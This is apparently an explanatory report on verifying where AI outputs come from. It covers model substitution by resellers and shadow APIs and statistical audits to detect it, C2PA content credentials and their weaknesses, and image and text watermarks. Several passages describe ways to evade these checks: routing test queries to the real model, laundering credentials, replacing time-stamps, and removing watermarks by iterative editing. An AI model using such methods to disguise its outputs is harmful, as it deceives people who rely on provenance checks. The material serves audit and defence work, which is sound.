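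These instructions can change a model's answers considerably. *Position is Power* tested six commercial models, placing the same information about a demographic group either in the system prompt or in the user's message. All six described the groups with more bias when the information was in the system prompt. Two applications could therefore use the same model, receive the same question and give noticeably different answers.

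An application's developer may also have trained the model further on its own data. Hopkins and colleagues compare the mixture to a blended soup because it is hard to tell from the finished model which components went into it.

### Silent substitution

A reseller can also charge for one model and run another. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lists the likely substitutes: a smaller model from the same family, a model from another family, a version with extra training, or a quantised version, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory and computing time. Companies usually do this to cut costs, but they may also divert requests because the proper model is overloaded. Either way, the customer sees the name and price of the model they ordered.

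When Cai and colleagues asked models what they were, the models usually identified their family and developer correctly. They correctly answered direct questions about details such as their size or whether they were quantised less than 5% of the time. A hidden instruction to claim another identity also made the answers much less reliable, although some models occasionally contradicted it.

### Comparing answers with a reference

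A better method, set out in *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024), examines the model's answers instead of relying on its description of itself. The tester sends the same prompts to the suspect service and to a trusted copy of the model, then measures whether answers differ more between the two sources than within each one. To check whether chance could explain the gap, the tester can repeatedly shuffle all the answers into two random groups and see how often a gap that large appears.

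With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, their best test had a median power of 77.4%, meaning it caught a typical alteration, such as quantisation or a watermark, about three times in four. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints, which are addresses where a company serves a particular model. Nine companies ran them in summer 2024, and all offered versions of Meta's Llama. Eleven endpoints gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's published model, and only two of the nine companies had disclosed changes that would alter the answers. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the companies whose endpoints all passed.

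In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) use a simpler kind of question. They ask a model to pick at random from a short list, because each model picks some options more often than others, and these options differ between models. In an invented example, a tester asks a trusted service and a reseller to choose a colour, 100 times each.

| | Red | Blue | Green |
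|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted service | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| Reseller | 40 | 35 | 25 |
| Expected from each if they are the same | 50 | 32.5 | 17.5 |

The expected counts are the averages of the two rows. For each of the six observed counts, the tester squares its distance from the expected count and divides by the expected count. The six results add up to the chi-squared statistic:

χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected ≈ 10.8

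With three possible answers, two identical services would produce a value above 5.99 only about 5% of the time. They would produce a value of 10.8 or higher about 0.45% of the time (e^(−10.8/2) ≈ 0.0045), so the tester has good reason to think the reseller's answers come from a different source or different settings.

Some questions separate a given pair of models badly, so Miao and colleagues ask five and combine the five probabilities, or *p*-values, in a way that gives most weight to the smallest:

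T = (1/5) Σ tan[π(½ − *p*)], combined *p* = ½ − arctan(T)/π

If the colour question gives a *p*-value of 0.0045 and the other four each give an uninformative 0.5, T is about 14.2 and the combined *p*-value is 0.022, below the usual limit of 0.05. A plain average of the five would be 0.4, so the tester would miss the difference.

In trials that substituted each of 16 current models for every other, this method clearly distinguished honest service from full substitution. Each audit took 250 requests, at an estimated cost of 0.3 to 4.8 cents for the four models that Miao and colleagues priced. For those four, the test was correct more than 99.5% of the time.

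Partial substitution is much harder to detect. Suppose the reseller in the example sends only one request in five to the cheaper model. Its expected counts are then 56, 31 and 13, and χ² falls from 10.8 to about 0.55, a value that chance alone would often produce. The tester would need roughly 1,100 answers from each service for proportions like these to pass the 5% threshold. Cai and colleagues similarly found that, when a fifth of the answers came from a quantised substitute, the test they took from Gao and colleagues did no better than chance.

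Newer methods do better, given enough questions. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) describes a method that requests random numbers and strings, and uses a pilot to work out how many requests an audit needs. Where two models' answers differed enough for the method to work, it detected substitution 85% of the time when 30% of answers were substituted, with false alarms in 1.7% of honest cases. Miao and colleagues' method can also estimate the share of substituted answers, with a typical error below two percentage points at 500 answers per question, though they tested it on simulated mixes of stored answers, not on a live reseller.

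### What customers of shadow APIs received

Zhang, Jiang and their co-authors call a service a shadow API if it sells access to a company's models through its own credentials, doesn't document where it gets that access, and bypasses the company's regional restrictions. Routing services that disclose their routes, such as OpenRouter, don't count. Many users are researchers in places such as China, where some developers don't sell access. Among 92 projects from two 2024 conferences that called a model through an API, 21 used at least one shadow API. A wider search of public code found 17 shadow APIs and 187 papers that used them, 116 of which were accepted by peer-reviewed conferences or journals. Individuals without a verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services.

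Zhang and colleagues tested three of the services on eight models each, for a total of 24 endpoints. A fingerprinting tool compared the answers with those of known models and picked the closest match. For 11 endpoints (45.8%), the closest match was not the advertised model. In tests on endpoints the researchers had set up themselves, the tool wrongly flagged 3% of cases in which the endpoint served the model it claimed to. At that rate, 24 endpoints serving the advertised models would produce fewer than one false alarm on average, so the 11 mismatches are unlikely to be mostly errors.

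Identifying what the customers received instead is harder. In four of the 11 cases, the closest match was a larger or newer model than the one on offer, which a service trying to save money would be unlikely to substitute. On two services, "GPT-5" most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model. Yet it scored only about two to eight percentage points below the official GPT-5 on a competition mathematics test, much closer than such a small model should come. The match was also loose. The tool can only choose from the models in its library, so the real model may have been missing from it, or the services may have mixed several models. In a second test, from Gao and colleagues, these answers also differed from the official ones. There is therefore good evidence that these customers did not get the same service as OpenAI's own, but only weak evidence that they got GLM-4-9B.

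Even services whose model matched the advertised one could perform worse than expected. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched on all three services that were tested, but its accuracy on medical exam questions fell from 83.8% on Google's own API to about 37% on those services. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the services may have run the real model with less reasoning to save money. Price had no detectable relation to lost accuracy, although 24 endpoints are too few to rule out a modest one.

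Shadow APIs can harm people who have never used one. In one safety test, the official Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 for harmful answers, and the three shadow versions scored about 0.67. A researcher who ran this test through a shadow API and published the result would have made Google's model look safer than it was.

*Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026) also tests ordinary gateways, using only what a normal customer can see. It checks billing, response times and long conversations as well as single answers. According to Zhang, Zhang and Qin, it found silent downgrades, model switches and billing discrepancies.

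### What the tests cannot show

Answers can differ for reasons other than a change of model. Miao and colleagues kept the model the same and changed only its settings or instructions. Some of the changes they classed as minor, a group that includes neutral system prompts and shorter output limits, often caused failures. GPT-6 Sol failed every time under every large change they tried on it, including a long but irrelevant passage of added text. An application that adds its own instructions could therefore fail a test of whether it uses the model it names, even if it does.

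Honest hosts of the same model can also differ from each other. Zhang, Zhang and Qin compared pairs of companies that offered the same model, and their test flagged 14 of 15 pairs as different. They attribute this to quantisation and differences in low-level software. A buyer who uses such a strict test therefore has to decide how much difference is acceptable.

A service can pass a test and still substitute another model. If it recognises test questions, it can send them to the real model and everything else to a cheaper one. It can also change models the day after an audit. Zhang, Zhang and Qin also cite the GhostPrint study, which showed that further training can make a weaker model pass fingerprint tests. For a closed model, the tester needs access to the official API for comparison, but many people use shadow APIs because they lack that access.

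The most serious limit of these tests for provenance is that they examine a service, not a particular output. An audit in December can show that a reseller is running the wrong model at that time, but not which model wrote a report the previous July. Finding that out requires a log from when the report was written, and for AI agents the log has to cover actions as well as words.

Stronger evidence requires the host's cooperation. Some hosts supply log probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each word. Cai and colleagues found them more informative than text alone, but the tester needs a copy of the model for comparison. Hosts can provide stronger evidence by running the model in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that can certify which software and model it is running. In a trial with 64 simultaneous requests, this reduced total output by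 less than 3% but increased the wait for the first word by 16%. Customers would then have to trust the chip maker instead of the host. The host must also choose to use this method, and a company that is substituting models has a strong incentive not to.

### Checking an output against a claimed generator

Other methods analyse the output. For text, a classifier can learn each model's style from samples. Cai and colleagues cite earlier work in which such a classifier was about 98% accurate at telling different models apart and around 80% accurate for larger and smaller models of the same series. In their own trials, the same approach did no better than chance at distinguishing a model from its quantised version. Such a classifier is also limited to the models in its training data, so if the true source is missing, it can attribute the text to the wrong model with some confidence.

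*Retrosynthesis of Synthetic Media for Explainable AI Provenance Forensics* (Lin, Chang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to check whether a platform made a disputed picture, for systems that turn one picture into another. Before generation, the platform slightly alters the customer's input picture so that software can later recover it from the output. To check a disputed picture, the platform recovers the supposed input, runs it through the generator again and compares the result with the disputed picture pixel by pixel. If the platform made the picture, the two should be nearly identical.

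In tests by Lin and colleagues, the average error was at most 13.3 for the platform's own pictures and at least 33 for real photographs and other generators' pictures. With a threshold of 20, the method made no mistakes. The margin is wide, but they tested only two generators, Pix2Pix and CycleGAN, both much older than today's image generators. The method also works only if the platform prepared the input when the picture was made, so it can't settle a dispute about a picture made before the platform adopted the method.

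It would not help with the harbour picture, which was generated from a typed sentence and so has no input picture to recover. Even a version that worked on such pictures would need someone to name the generator first, and the school-book publisher could not.

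## What content credentials record and what their signatures prove

The school-book publisher could have named the model company if the harbour picture had arrived with a record of its origin. A content credential is signed metadata meant to provide that record, stating how a file was made and what later happened to it. The format comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which has more than 300 members. According to the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2025), the coalition began in 2021, when an Adobe initiative merged with one led by Microsoft and the BBC. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Sony also sit on its steering committee, so it has support from companies that make cameras, editing software, AI models and social networks.

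### From the picture to the signature

The signed block of statements in a content credential is called the manifest, and it has three parts. Assertions are the individual statements, such as "created" or "edited". The claim is a list of the assertions, and the claim signature is a digital signature on that list. C2PA (2025), an explanation by the coalition's technical group, mentions 20 standard assertions. Every manifest needs two of them, a list of actions and a "hard binding" that ties the manifest to one exact file.

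For the harbour picture, the model company's software would go through these steps:

1. It writes the assertions. One records that the software created the picture and classes it as AI output, using a vocabulary from IPTC, a technical standards body for the news industry.
2. It computes a hash of the file, a short string that depends on every byte it covers. Changing one pixel gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same one. The hash goes into the hard binding.
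3. It hashes each assertion and lists those hashes in the claim.
4. It signs the claim with a private key, which only the company should have, and adds a certificate that contains the matching public key and the company's name.
5. It may also ask an outside time-stamping authority to certify the date and time.

In symbols, with H for the hash function:

h = H(the bytes that the hard binding covers)

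aᵢ = H(assertion *i*), where one of the assertions contains h

s = Sign(private key, claim containing a₁, a₂, …, aₙ)

A validator, a program that checks credentials, uses the public key to confirm that s belongs to the claim and then recomputes the hashes. If someone has brightened the sky, the file no longer produces h and the check fails. A forger could write the new hash into the hard binding, but that assertion would then no longer match its own hash in the claim. Correcting the claim would break the signature, and the forger would need the private key to make a new one.

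The hard binding doesn't cover the whole file. The manifest usually sits inside the picture file, so the hash has to skip it, and the standard lets software leave out other parts too.

Anyone can make a key and a certificate with the name "Reuters" on it. Validators therefore check that a chain of certificates links the signer to a certificate authority on the C2PA Trust List, much as a web browser does before it shows a site as secure. Version 2.3 of the C2PA specification, from December 2025, grades manifests as well-formed, valid or trusted. A well-formed manifest follows the rules of the format. A valid one also has an intact signature and a certificate that was in date, with no sign that its issuer has revoked (cancelled) it. A trusted one also has a certificate that leads back to an approved authority.

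The signer is a device or program, not a person. Since version 2.0, from January 2024, the official list has covered certificates for devices and programs, and the specification no longer has a place for the names of the people involved. It also separates "created" assertions, which the signer vouches for, from "gathered" ones, which the signer only passes on. Information that a person types in belongs in the gathered group. If the photographer enters "Fishing harbour at dawn, northern Portugal" in an editing program, a valid manifest can include her words without the program's maker vouching for them.

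### Ingredients

When somebody edits a picture with software that supports the standard, the program makes a new manifest and lists the old file as an ingredient. If someone crops a picture, the original is the "parent" of the new version. A picture placed in a page design is a "component", and a prompt given to an image generator is an "input". The program checks the ingredient's manifest, records the result and should copy that manifest into the new file.

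If every program in the harbour chain did this, the publisher could open the final file and trace its history back to the model company without asking anyone in between. The model company is three parties beyond the publisher's accountability horizon of two steps.

Later parties may remove some details from an ingredient's manifest, such as a location. The software must record the removal, and it must not remove the list of actions or the hard binding.

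The standard also allows gaps in a file's record. Someone may change a file without updating its record, and a program may then sign it again. According to C2PA's explanation, people can still trust such a file based on its latest signer. This is convenient for archives, but it also makes laundering possible. If the photographer's picture has lost its manifest, an editing program can open the file and sign a new manifest that starts from that point. Validators can display the gap because they have a code for an ingredient of unknown provenance. But a picture editor who sees only a valid credential and the name of a famous software company may rely on that name in place of the missing record, which is the fourth condition of provenance laundering.

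### Where the record breaks

Suppose the model company signs the harbour picture and the phone app saves it intact. The table follows it from there.

| Step | What the software does | What a validator finds in the new file |
|---|---|---|
| Export from an editor that supports C2PA | Signs a new manifest and keeps the old one as an ingredient | A valid manifest, with the AI origin one step back |
| Export from an editor that doesn't | Saves the pixels, often without the manifest | Nothing, or a manifest that no longer matches |
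| Resizing on the library's website | Makes a smaller file | Nothing, or a manifest that no longer matches |
| Upload to a social network | May read the manifest, then makes its own compressed copies | Often nothing, even if the network shows a label beside the picture |

Resizing barely changes what a viewer sees, but it changes nearly all the bytes, so a hash check fails for a smaller copy just as it does for a doctored one. The standard has an action for resizing, so the library could keep the record intact by signing a new manifest for every size it produces. That takes a certificate and some engineering, and the library may see little reason to do it until customers ask.

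C2PA addresses such losses with a "soft binding", which identifies the picture by its content instead of its exact bytes. The soft binding can be a fingerprint, or a watermark that contains an identification number. Either can be used to find a copy of the manifest in an online repository. C2PA calls a credential with such a backup "durable".

Plain text has no obvious place for a manifest. Version 2.3 of the specification added a way to embed one as a run of invisible characters. A help-desk reply sent under the name "Anna" could in principle carry a signed statement that a model wrote it, but retyping the reply would remove the statement.

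### What a valid signature proves

A trusted manifest that passes every check proves only that someone signed the claim with the private key behind an approved certificate, and that the bytes under the hard binding have not changed since. In its explanation, C2PA disclaims any judgement about whether the provenance data is "true". Young and colleagues, who work for one of the coalition's founders, write that trust in the content depends on how much the viewer trusts the signer.

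How far a signed statement can be trusted depends on what the signer could know and whether anyone would gain from a false one. A company that signs "AI created this" on its own model's output knows the statement is true and has little reason to lie. But a signed statement that a camera took a picture can make the picture more valuable, so people have a reason to obtain the signature dishonestly.

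Passing off an AI picture as a photograph may not require a false statement, because a camera that photographs the picture on a screen can truthfully sign that it captured an image. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* adds a check that the subject was a real three-dimensional object, but only for still pictures. This check would be unnecessary if the signature alone proved that the subject was real. Apple has built its own system outside C2PA, an iPhone 18 Pro mode called Reference Image that signs pixel data at the sensor. According to InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026), developers raised the same objection about photographing a screen.

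Software can also sign a false statement. Nemecek and colleagues showed this with valid manifests that listed pictures as human-authored even though the pictures' watermarks identified them as AI output.

### How often a label reaches the viewer

In October 2025 Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, reported a test of five platforms that had promised to label AI content. Over three weeks it published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%. TikTok labelled only videos from its own AI tool, while Google and Meta regularly failed to label the output of their own tools.

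In a second audit in March 2026, Indicator used tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI to make more than 200 images and videos, then posted them on the same platforms. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, or 14%, and was the only platform that had not improved since October.

IPTC found that the results differed so much because the tools record AI origin in different ways and each platform reads only some of them.

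| Tool | How it marks AI output | LinkedIn | Pinterest | Instagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | C2PA manifest, simpler form | Labelled | Labelled | Apparently doesn't read C2PA |
| Google | C2PA manifest, more complex form | Labelled | Missed | Apparently doesn't read C2PA |
| Meta | Ordinary unsigned metadata | Missed | Labelled | Labelled some |

LinkedIn and Pinterest each recognised output from two of the three companies, which is probably where the 67% comes from. The percentage therefore depends as much on Indicator's mix of tools as on the platforms. If nine in ten of the test files had come from Meta, LinkedIn would have scored about 10%. Files from one tool also tend to pass or fail together on a given platform, so hundreds of posts give less information than their number suggests.

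All the posts contained AI content, so the audits measured missed labels but could not detect labels wrongly applied to real photographs. Indicator made and posted the files itself. It did not test pictures that had passed through a stock library and a designer, which would probably have been labeled less often. The audits also did not test signatures as such, since Pinterest labeled content with Meta's unsigned metadata, which anyone can edit, as well as content with OpenAI's signed manifest. IPTC recommends that AI companies use both the metadata and a signed manifest.

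Andy Parsons, who works on content authenticity at Adobe, told Indicator that platforms sometimes read manifests but use the data only internally. A viewer then can't tell a picture with no manifest from one whose manifest the platform read but didn't show.

### How few published pictures have a manifest

IPTC also runs a crawler, Metawatch, that fetches pictures from websites and looks for a manifest inside each file. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* reports that by 1 July 2026 the crawler had analysed 6,845 images and found manifests in 15, or 0.22%. Four were on IPTC's own website, and the other 11 were on seven sites, mostly news sites, in countries including Kyrgyzstan, Chad and Japan.

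OpenAI had signed six of the 15 manifests, more than any other company. No camera maker had signed any. Thirteen manifests passed validation. One failed because the file had changed after signing, which typically happens when a delivery network compresses pictures, and one had an expired certificate.

In mid-2026, almost no picture on the sites Metawatch crawled came with a credential that an editor could check. The 0.22% figure covers only the pictures Metawatch fetched, and a crawl of other sites could give a different one. The crawl also can't distinguish pictures that never had a manifest from pictures that lost one on the way to the website, and it would miss a manifest that a publisher stores elsewhere. The number of finds rose from five to 15 between the runs of 3 and 15 June, but with so few, a handful of pictures on two or three sites could account for most of the increase.

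### The Nikon certificates

On 27 August 2025 Nikon released firmware that let its Z6 III camera sign photographs. Eight days later the company confirmed a fault, after the photographer Adam Horshack got the camera to validate a picture from another camera that had no certificate. He later got it to sign a wholly AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) quotes Nikon's email telling customers that it would invalidate every certificate it had issued for the feature.

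Honest photographers lost out too, because Nikon said in an email that they could no longer use the credentials on their pictures as proof of provenance. According to C2PA's security notes, an issuer can limit revocation to signatures from a certain period, but that would not have helped much here, since the fault had been in the feature from its launch.

The fakes continued to pass because the available validation tools did not check by default whether a certificate had been revoked, although they could. When Horshack forced the check, his fakes failed. Nikon could do little about the default because other organisations maintain the tools. Cameras that already had a certificate could also keep signing as long as their owners did not connect them to Nikon's service.

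### What the security analysis found

*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) dates Nikon's revocation to November 2025. Months later, Adobe's Inspect tool still reported the signature on Horshack's AI picture as valid, while Verifieddit, another certified validator, reported it as invalid. Neither tool mentioned the revocation.

Golaszewski and colleagues examined version 2.2 of the C2PA specification, a selection of validators and C2PA's certification programme. They also carried out a formal analysis, using mathematical models to work out what an attacker could do within the protocol's rules. They conclude that C2PA meets neither of its two stated security goals, which are to reveal tampering with the claim and with the protected part of the file. They say it also fails three further goals they consider essential: agreement on the time of signing,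 agreement between validators, and protection of the entire file. C2PA had not promised to meet those three, so this second finding is mainly a criticism of its design.

Revocation is the most serious problem, because a signature means little if a validator accepts a revoked key. Version 2.3 has validators use any revocation information inside the file but leaves the online check optional, partly for privacy, since the query can reveal which picture someone is examining. Golaszewski and colleagues reply that validators could download lists of revoked certificates, which would protect privacy better. The specification rules out such lists because they can be large and slow to download. For a newsroom checking pictures from a war, that delay seems acceptable.

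Someone can replace a time-stamp without detection, because the time-stamp protects the signature but nothing in the signed data refers back to the time-stamp. An honest authority certifies only the current time, so a replacement from one would make a picture look newer than it is. Somebody could use this to pass off an old picture of an explosion as today's.

The parts of a file that the signature doesn't cover can also mislead viewers. Google's Pixel 10 Pro left the location out of the protected bytes. When the team changed the location in one of the phone's pictures, a certified validator displayed the false location without a warning. Under C2PA's rules, the signer doesn't vouch for location data in ordinary metadata, but a viewer who sees it on a verification page is unlikely to know that.

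Validators can disagree for legitimate reasons, such as using different trust lists. C2PA has been replacing an interim list with its official one, and it treats pictures signed under the old list as valid only under a "legacy" model. Golaszewski and colleagues also found contradictions between certified validators, which they attribute to loose rules and to missing information, such as the version of the standard. A picture desk that uses two validators could get conflicting answers, including about whether an AI made the picture.

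Credentials can also expire. An image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed validation in January 2025 but failed a year later, although the file had not changed. US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months. According to C2PA's security notes, validators can check manifests indefinitely. This depends on a trusted time-stamp, which is optional and easy to forget. A validator uses the time-stamp to check whether the certificate was in date at that time, and uses the current date if there isn't one. A camera that is offline when it signs can't get a time-stamp then, but someone can add one later if the certificate is still in date.

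Golaszewski and colleagues say that version 2.3 of the standard and the Pixel 10 Pro adopted some of their suggestions, but that version 2.4, from April 2026, addressed none of their remaining concerns. Version 2.3 has an optional field for the version of the standard used to make a manifest. This should reduce contradictions, although validators may ignore the field. Young and colleagues add that certificates now indicate how secure the signing device or program is, so a validator could show a signature from a poorly protected device differently from one made in secure hardware.

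In January 2025 the NSA and its Australian, Canadian and British counterparts suggested content credentials for crime-scene photographs and other evidence, and urged organisations to start preparing. Golaszewski and colleagues, one of whom works at the NSA, advise against relying on them yet for journalism or legal evidence. This later advice is based on more testing. It also addresses the harder problem of proving that a picture is genuine to someone who expects cheating. The harbour photographer does not need to replace a time-stamp or steal a key, because saving a new file may remove the whole manifest. Forgery would become more attractive if picture desks insisted on credentials, since an agency like SalamPix would then need them to sell anything.

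### Recovering a lost manifest

Young and colleagues argue for combining signed manifests with watermarks. If the model company had watermarked the harbour picture and stored the manifest in a repository, the publisher's software could read the number in the watermark, fetch the manifest and check its signature. The publisher would not need to know the model company's name beforehand or ask the designer, the library or the photographer anything. The NSA's information sheet mentions experiments in which this kind of recovery worked even from printed copies, so a teacher with the finished book might be able to recover the manifest too.

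The recovered manifest describes the original file. The published picture has been cropped and resized, so it no longer matches the hard binding, and the signature can't show what changed. A small preview image in the manifest would let a person compare the original with the published picture, and Young and colleagues recommend that verification sites display such previews where possible.

Fingerprints work without changing the picture in advance, but they find near matches, so they might match pictures of two similar harbours at dawn. C2PA recommends that a person review any manifest found this way. Young and colleagues consider fingerprints too unreliable for automatic public results and too costly at large scale, and would use them only for manual investigations.

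Young and colleagues' proposal also does less for cameras than for AI companies. A model company can sign on its own well-protected servers, but the person holding an ordinary offline camera may be the one who wants to cheat. They conclude that high confidence in camera pictures requires secure hardware inside the device. Recovering a manifest also doesn't solve the problem of revoked certificates, because a validator that ignores revocation will accept a recovered manifest just as it would an embedded one.

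Somebody also has to run the repositories for as long as the pictures remain in use. C2PA does not operate a central repository, and its members have so far tested only trial versions of a decentralised search. Young and colleagues list repository design among the questions that still need research. A school book can stay in classrooms for ten years, so its publisher would need the model company's repository, or a copy, to last as long.

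## How watermarks work and what they survive

The school-book publisher can use a watermark to find a lost manifest only if software can still read the watermark after the image has been cropped, resized and saved again. People alter text in similar ways when they shorten a model's answer or paste part of it into a report.

### Hiding bits in a picture

Many modern image watermarks use two neural networks that a developer trains together. The encoder takes a picture and a message, which is a string of ones and zeros, and changes the pixels slightly to hold the message. The decoder tries to read the message back from a picture. During training, a step between the two damages the picture, for example by compressing or blurring it, so that the encoder hides messages in ways that survive such damage.

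This method works on any finished picture, including a photograph. Other watermarks are built into the image generator. Many generators start from random noise and turn it into a picture step by step, and some watermarking methods put a pattern into that noise. Other methods retrain part of the generator so that every picture it makes contains the message. *WARP* (Abud, Yakushev and colleagues, 2026) compares 26 watermarks that are added to finished pictures with six that are built into the generator. Some contain no message and only show whether the watermark is present, while the largest holds 1,024 bits.

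A decoder produces a string of bits from any picture, marked or not. If a company's message has 100 bits, an unmarked picture will match about 50 of them by chance, as 100 coin tosses would. To limit false alarms to one in 10,000 unmarked pictures, the rate that Abud and colleagues use, the company must require at least 69 matches. A damaged picture that still has 75 correct bits therefore counts as marked.

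A watermark that serves as a soft binding must be read more accurately than one that only identifies the company whose model made a picture, because a manifest's identification number with 25 wrong bits can't be used to find the manifest. Designers can add spare bits that correct some errors, but these leave less room for the number. Cropping a picture may therefore break the link to its manifest but leave enough of the watermark to show which company's model made it.

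### Choosing words with a secret key

Text has no pixels to adjust, and a reader can see every change. But a language model often has several equally good options for the next word, and its choices can form a pattern. (Models actually choose tokens, which are words or parts of words, but the principle is the same.)

In a method that Kirchenbauer and others proposed in 2023, software combines a secret key with the last few words and uses the result to divide the vocabulary into favoured words and the rest. It then slightly raises the odds of the favoured ones. Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025), in *Sandcastles in the Storm*, call this a "red-green" list. The division changes with the preceding words, so a reader won't notice any word turning up too often. Someone with the key can recreate every division, count the favoured words and calculate a score:

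z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here T is the number of words in the text, γ is the share of the vocabulary that the method favours at each point, and g is the number of favoured words in the text. An unmarked text should contain about γT favoured words by chance. The denominator is the standard deviation, so z is the number of standard deviations by which g exceeds γT.

Suppose a text has 200 words, γ is 0.5 and 130 of the words are favoured. An unmarked text would have about 100 favoured words by chance, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.1, so z is about 4.2. Fewer than one unmarked text in 50,000 would score that high.

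Now suppose an editor rewrites the second half without the model. The first half still has about 65 favoured words, and the new half has about 50 by chance. The expected total is 115, and z falls to about 2.1. A newspaper that used 2.1 as its threshold would wrongly flag roughly one in fifty articles written by people. If the editor scattered the same number of new words through the text, the score would fall further, because each new word also changes which of the words after it count as favoured.

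Watermarks in longer texts can survive more editing. If 65% of the words are favoured, z is 0.3 × √T, which gives 2.1 for 50 words and 8.5 for 800. If somebody rewrote half of an 800-word article, it would still score about 4.2.

### Four separate properties

People who call a watermark "robust" may mean quite different things. In the harbour case, four properties matter:

- **Surviving ordinary processing.** The library's software resizes the picture without anyone thinking about the watermark, and a decoder can still read it.
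- **Resisting deliberate removal.** The photographer wants the watermark gone, and she either fails or spoils the picture.
- **Resisting forgery.** Nobody can add the model company's watermark to a picture that its model didn't make.
- **Being readable by outsiders.** The publisher can check the picture without the model company's permission.

A watermark can have some of these properties without the others, and some of them conflict. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (Susser, Thickstun and Vidan, 2026) points out that a digital signature should break when somebody alters a document, whereas an AI watermark should survive alteration. A watermark that survives alteration can't show that the details are unchanged. If the designer painted a different name on one of the boats, the decoder would return the same result.

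Letting outsiders detect a watermark also makes it easier to remove, because anyone who can run the detector can check whether an attempt at removal has worked. This is one reason for companies to keep their keys secret and let outsiders check files only through a website.

Forging an AI watermark matters most when the picture is genuine. For example, a government could try to discredit a photograph of a protest by adding one. According to Susser and colleagues, traditional watermarks had to be hard to forge because they showed that something was authentic, while AI watermarks mainly need to be hard to remove. Researchers therefore test mainly for removal. *WARP* concentrates on removal and overwriting, so a watermark that does well in it could still be easy to copy.

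### What image watermarks survived in 2026 tests

Abud and colleagues tested 32 watermarks against 34 kinds of damage and attack, using 1,000 source images from each of two collections. *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) includes a resizing test of a watermark called TrustMark. In July, Reuters tested Meta's new public detector on pictures from Meta's own generator, Muse Image, and GDN Online carried the results.

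| Processing | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | Reuters, 40 pictures | Detector recognised all 40 |
| Cropping to about a third to a half of the original size | Reuters, the same 40 | Detector missed 55%, or 22 pictures |
| Resizing | *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms*, 1,097 images | TrustMark survived in 903 (82%) |
| Moderate compression, blur, brightness changes and small crops | Abud and colleagues, 2,000 images | Many modern watermarks survived |
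| Rotation, except by right angles | Abud and colleagues, 2,000 images | Many otherwise strong watermarks failed |
| Redrawing by another AI model | Abud and colleagues, 2,000 images | The worst losses, though some built-in watermarks held up much better |

With only 40 pictures, the true rate of misses after such crops could plausibly be from 40% to 70%. Book designers often crop this heavily. For example, cutting a 2:3 upright picture out of a standard 3:2 landscape photograph leaves 44% of its area. According to EBU Spotlight, part of the European Broadcasting Union, Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that the watermark should survive common edits but might not survive heavy cropping.

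Photographers also routinely rotate pictures to level a tilted horizon, especially in pictures of the sea. A turn of one or two degrees may harm a watermark less than the rotations in the benchmark. Some watermarks include a feature that estimates the rotation and corrects for it before reading the message, and Abud and colleagues found that these survived rotation better.

Most of these figures cover one change at a time, but the harbour picture goes through several. If a watermark survived resizing 82% of the time and a heavy crop 45% of the time, and the two were independent, it would survive both about 37% of the time. The two rates come from different watermarks, so this only illustrates how the losses compound.

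Someone may redraw an image with an AI model to attack its watermark or simply to edit the picture. Abud and colleagues found that software for restoring poor-quality images erased some watermarks, though less effectively than tools built for removal. A photographer who runs the harbour picture through an "enhance" feature could weaken its watermark without knowing it had one.

A second AI tool may also add its own watermark. Most existing watermarks survived when the new one used a different method. When it used the same method, it usually erased the first, except with some methods that give each user a separate key. Built-in watermarks were almost immune to later ones. Abud and colleagues therefore recommend them wherever a company controls the generator, as the model company in the harbour case does.

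### The impossibility result

No watermark in *WARP* survived everything, and there is a theoretical reason to expect this. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, call a watermark "strong" if an attacker with limited computing power cannot remove it without making the work noticeably worse. A "weak" one has to survive only a specified set of changes, and at the very least plain copying. They proved that strong watermarks are impossible under these premises:

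1. The attacker can judge quality, meaning that they can tell whether an altered work is still as good a response to the original request.
2. The attacker can make small random changes, and a reasonable share of these don't lower the quality.
3. A manageable number of such changes can lead from the original to almost any other good response, including ones quite unlike it.

The proof also assumes that the watermark rarely flags unmarked work, as any useful watermark must. Marked works must then be a small fraction of all the good responses to a request. An attacker who keeps changing a marked work and rejects changes that lower its quality will eventually reach something close to a random good response, which is very unlikely to be marked. The attacker doesn't need the key or even to know which watermarking method was used.

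The result only has to be as good as the original, and its meaning can differ. A student needs an essay that would get the same grade, and the photographer needs a harbour image that would sell as well. A contractor who must deliver an accurate translation has less freedom, because far fewer texts would be acceptable.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the first premise is realistic because a model that can write a good essay can usually recognise one. They tested the attack on three text watermarks. The average z score for the red-green method fell from 6.2 to 1.6, and GPT-4 judged the altered texts only slightly worse than the originals.

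Harel-Canada and colleagues tested the premises two years later and found them much less reliable. In 4,555 trials, models always correctly identified which of two starting texts an altered text came from, even after hundreds of edits, so the edits had not erased the traces of the original. The best automatic judge of quality scored about 77% against human judgements. The attacks removed watermarks 26% of the time, or about 10% after human reviewers excluded texts that had become worse.

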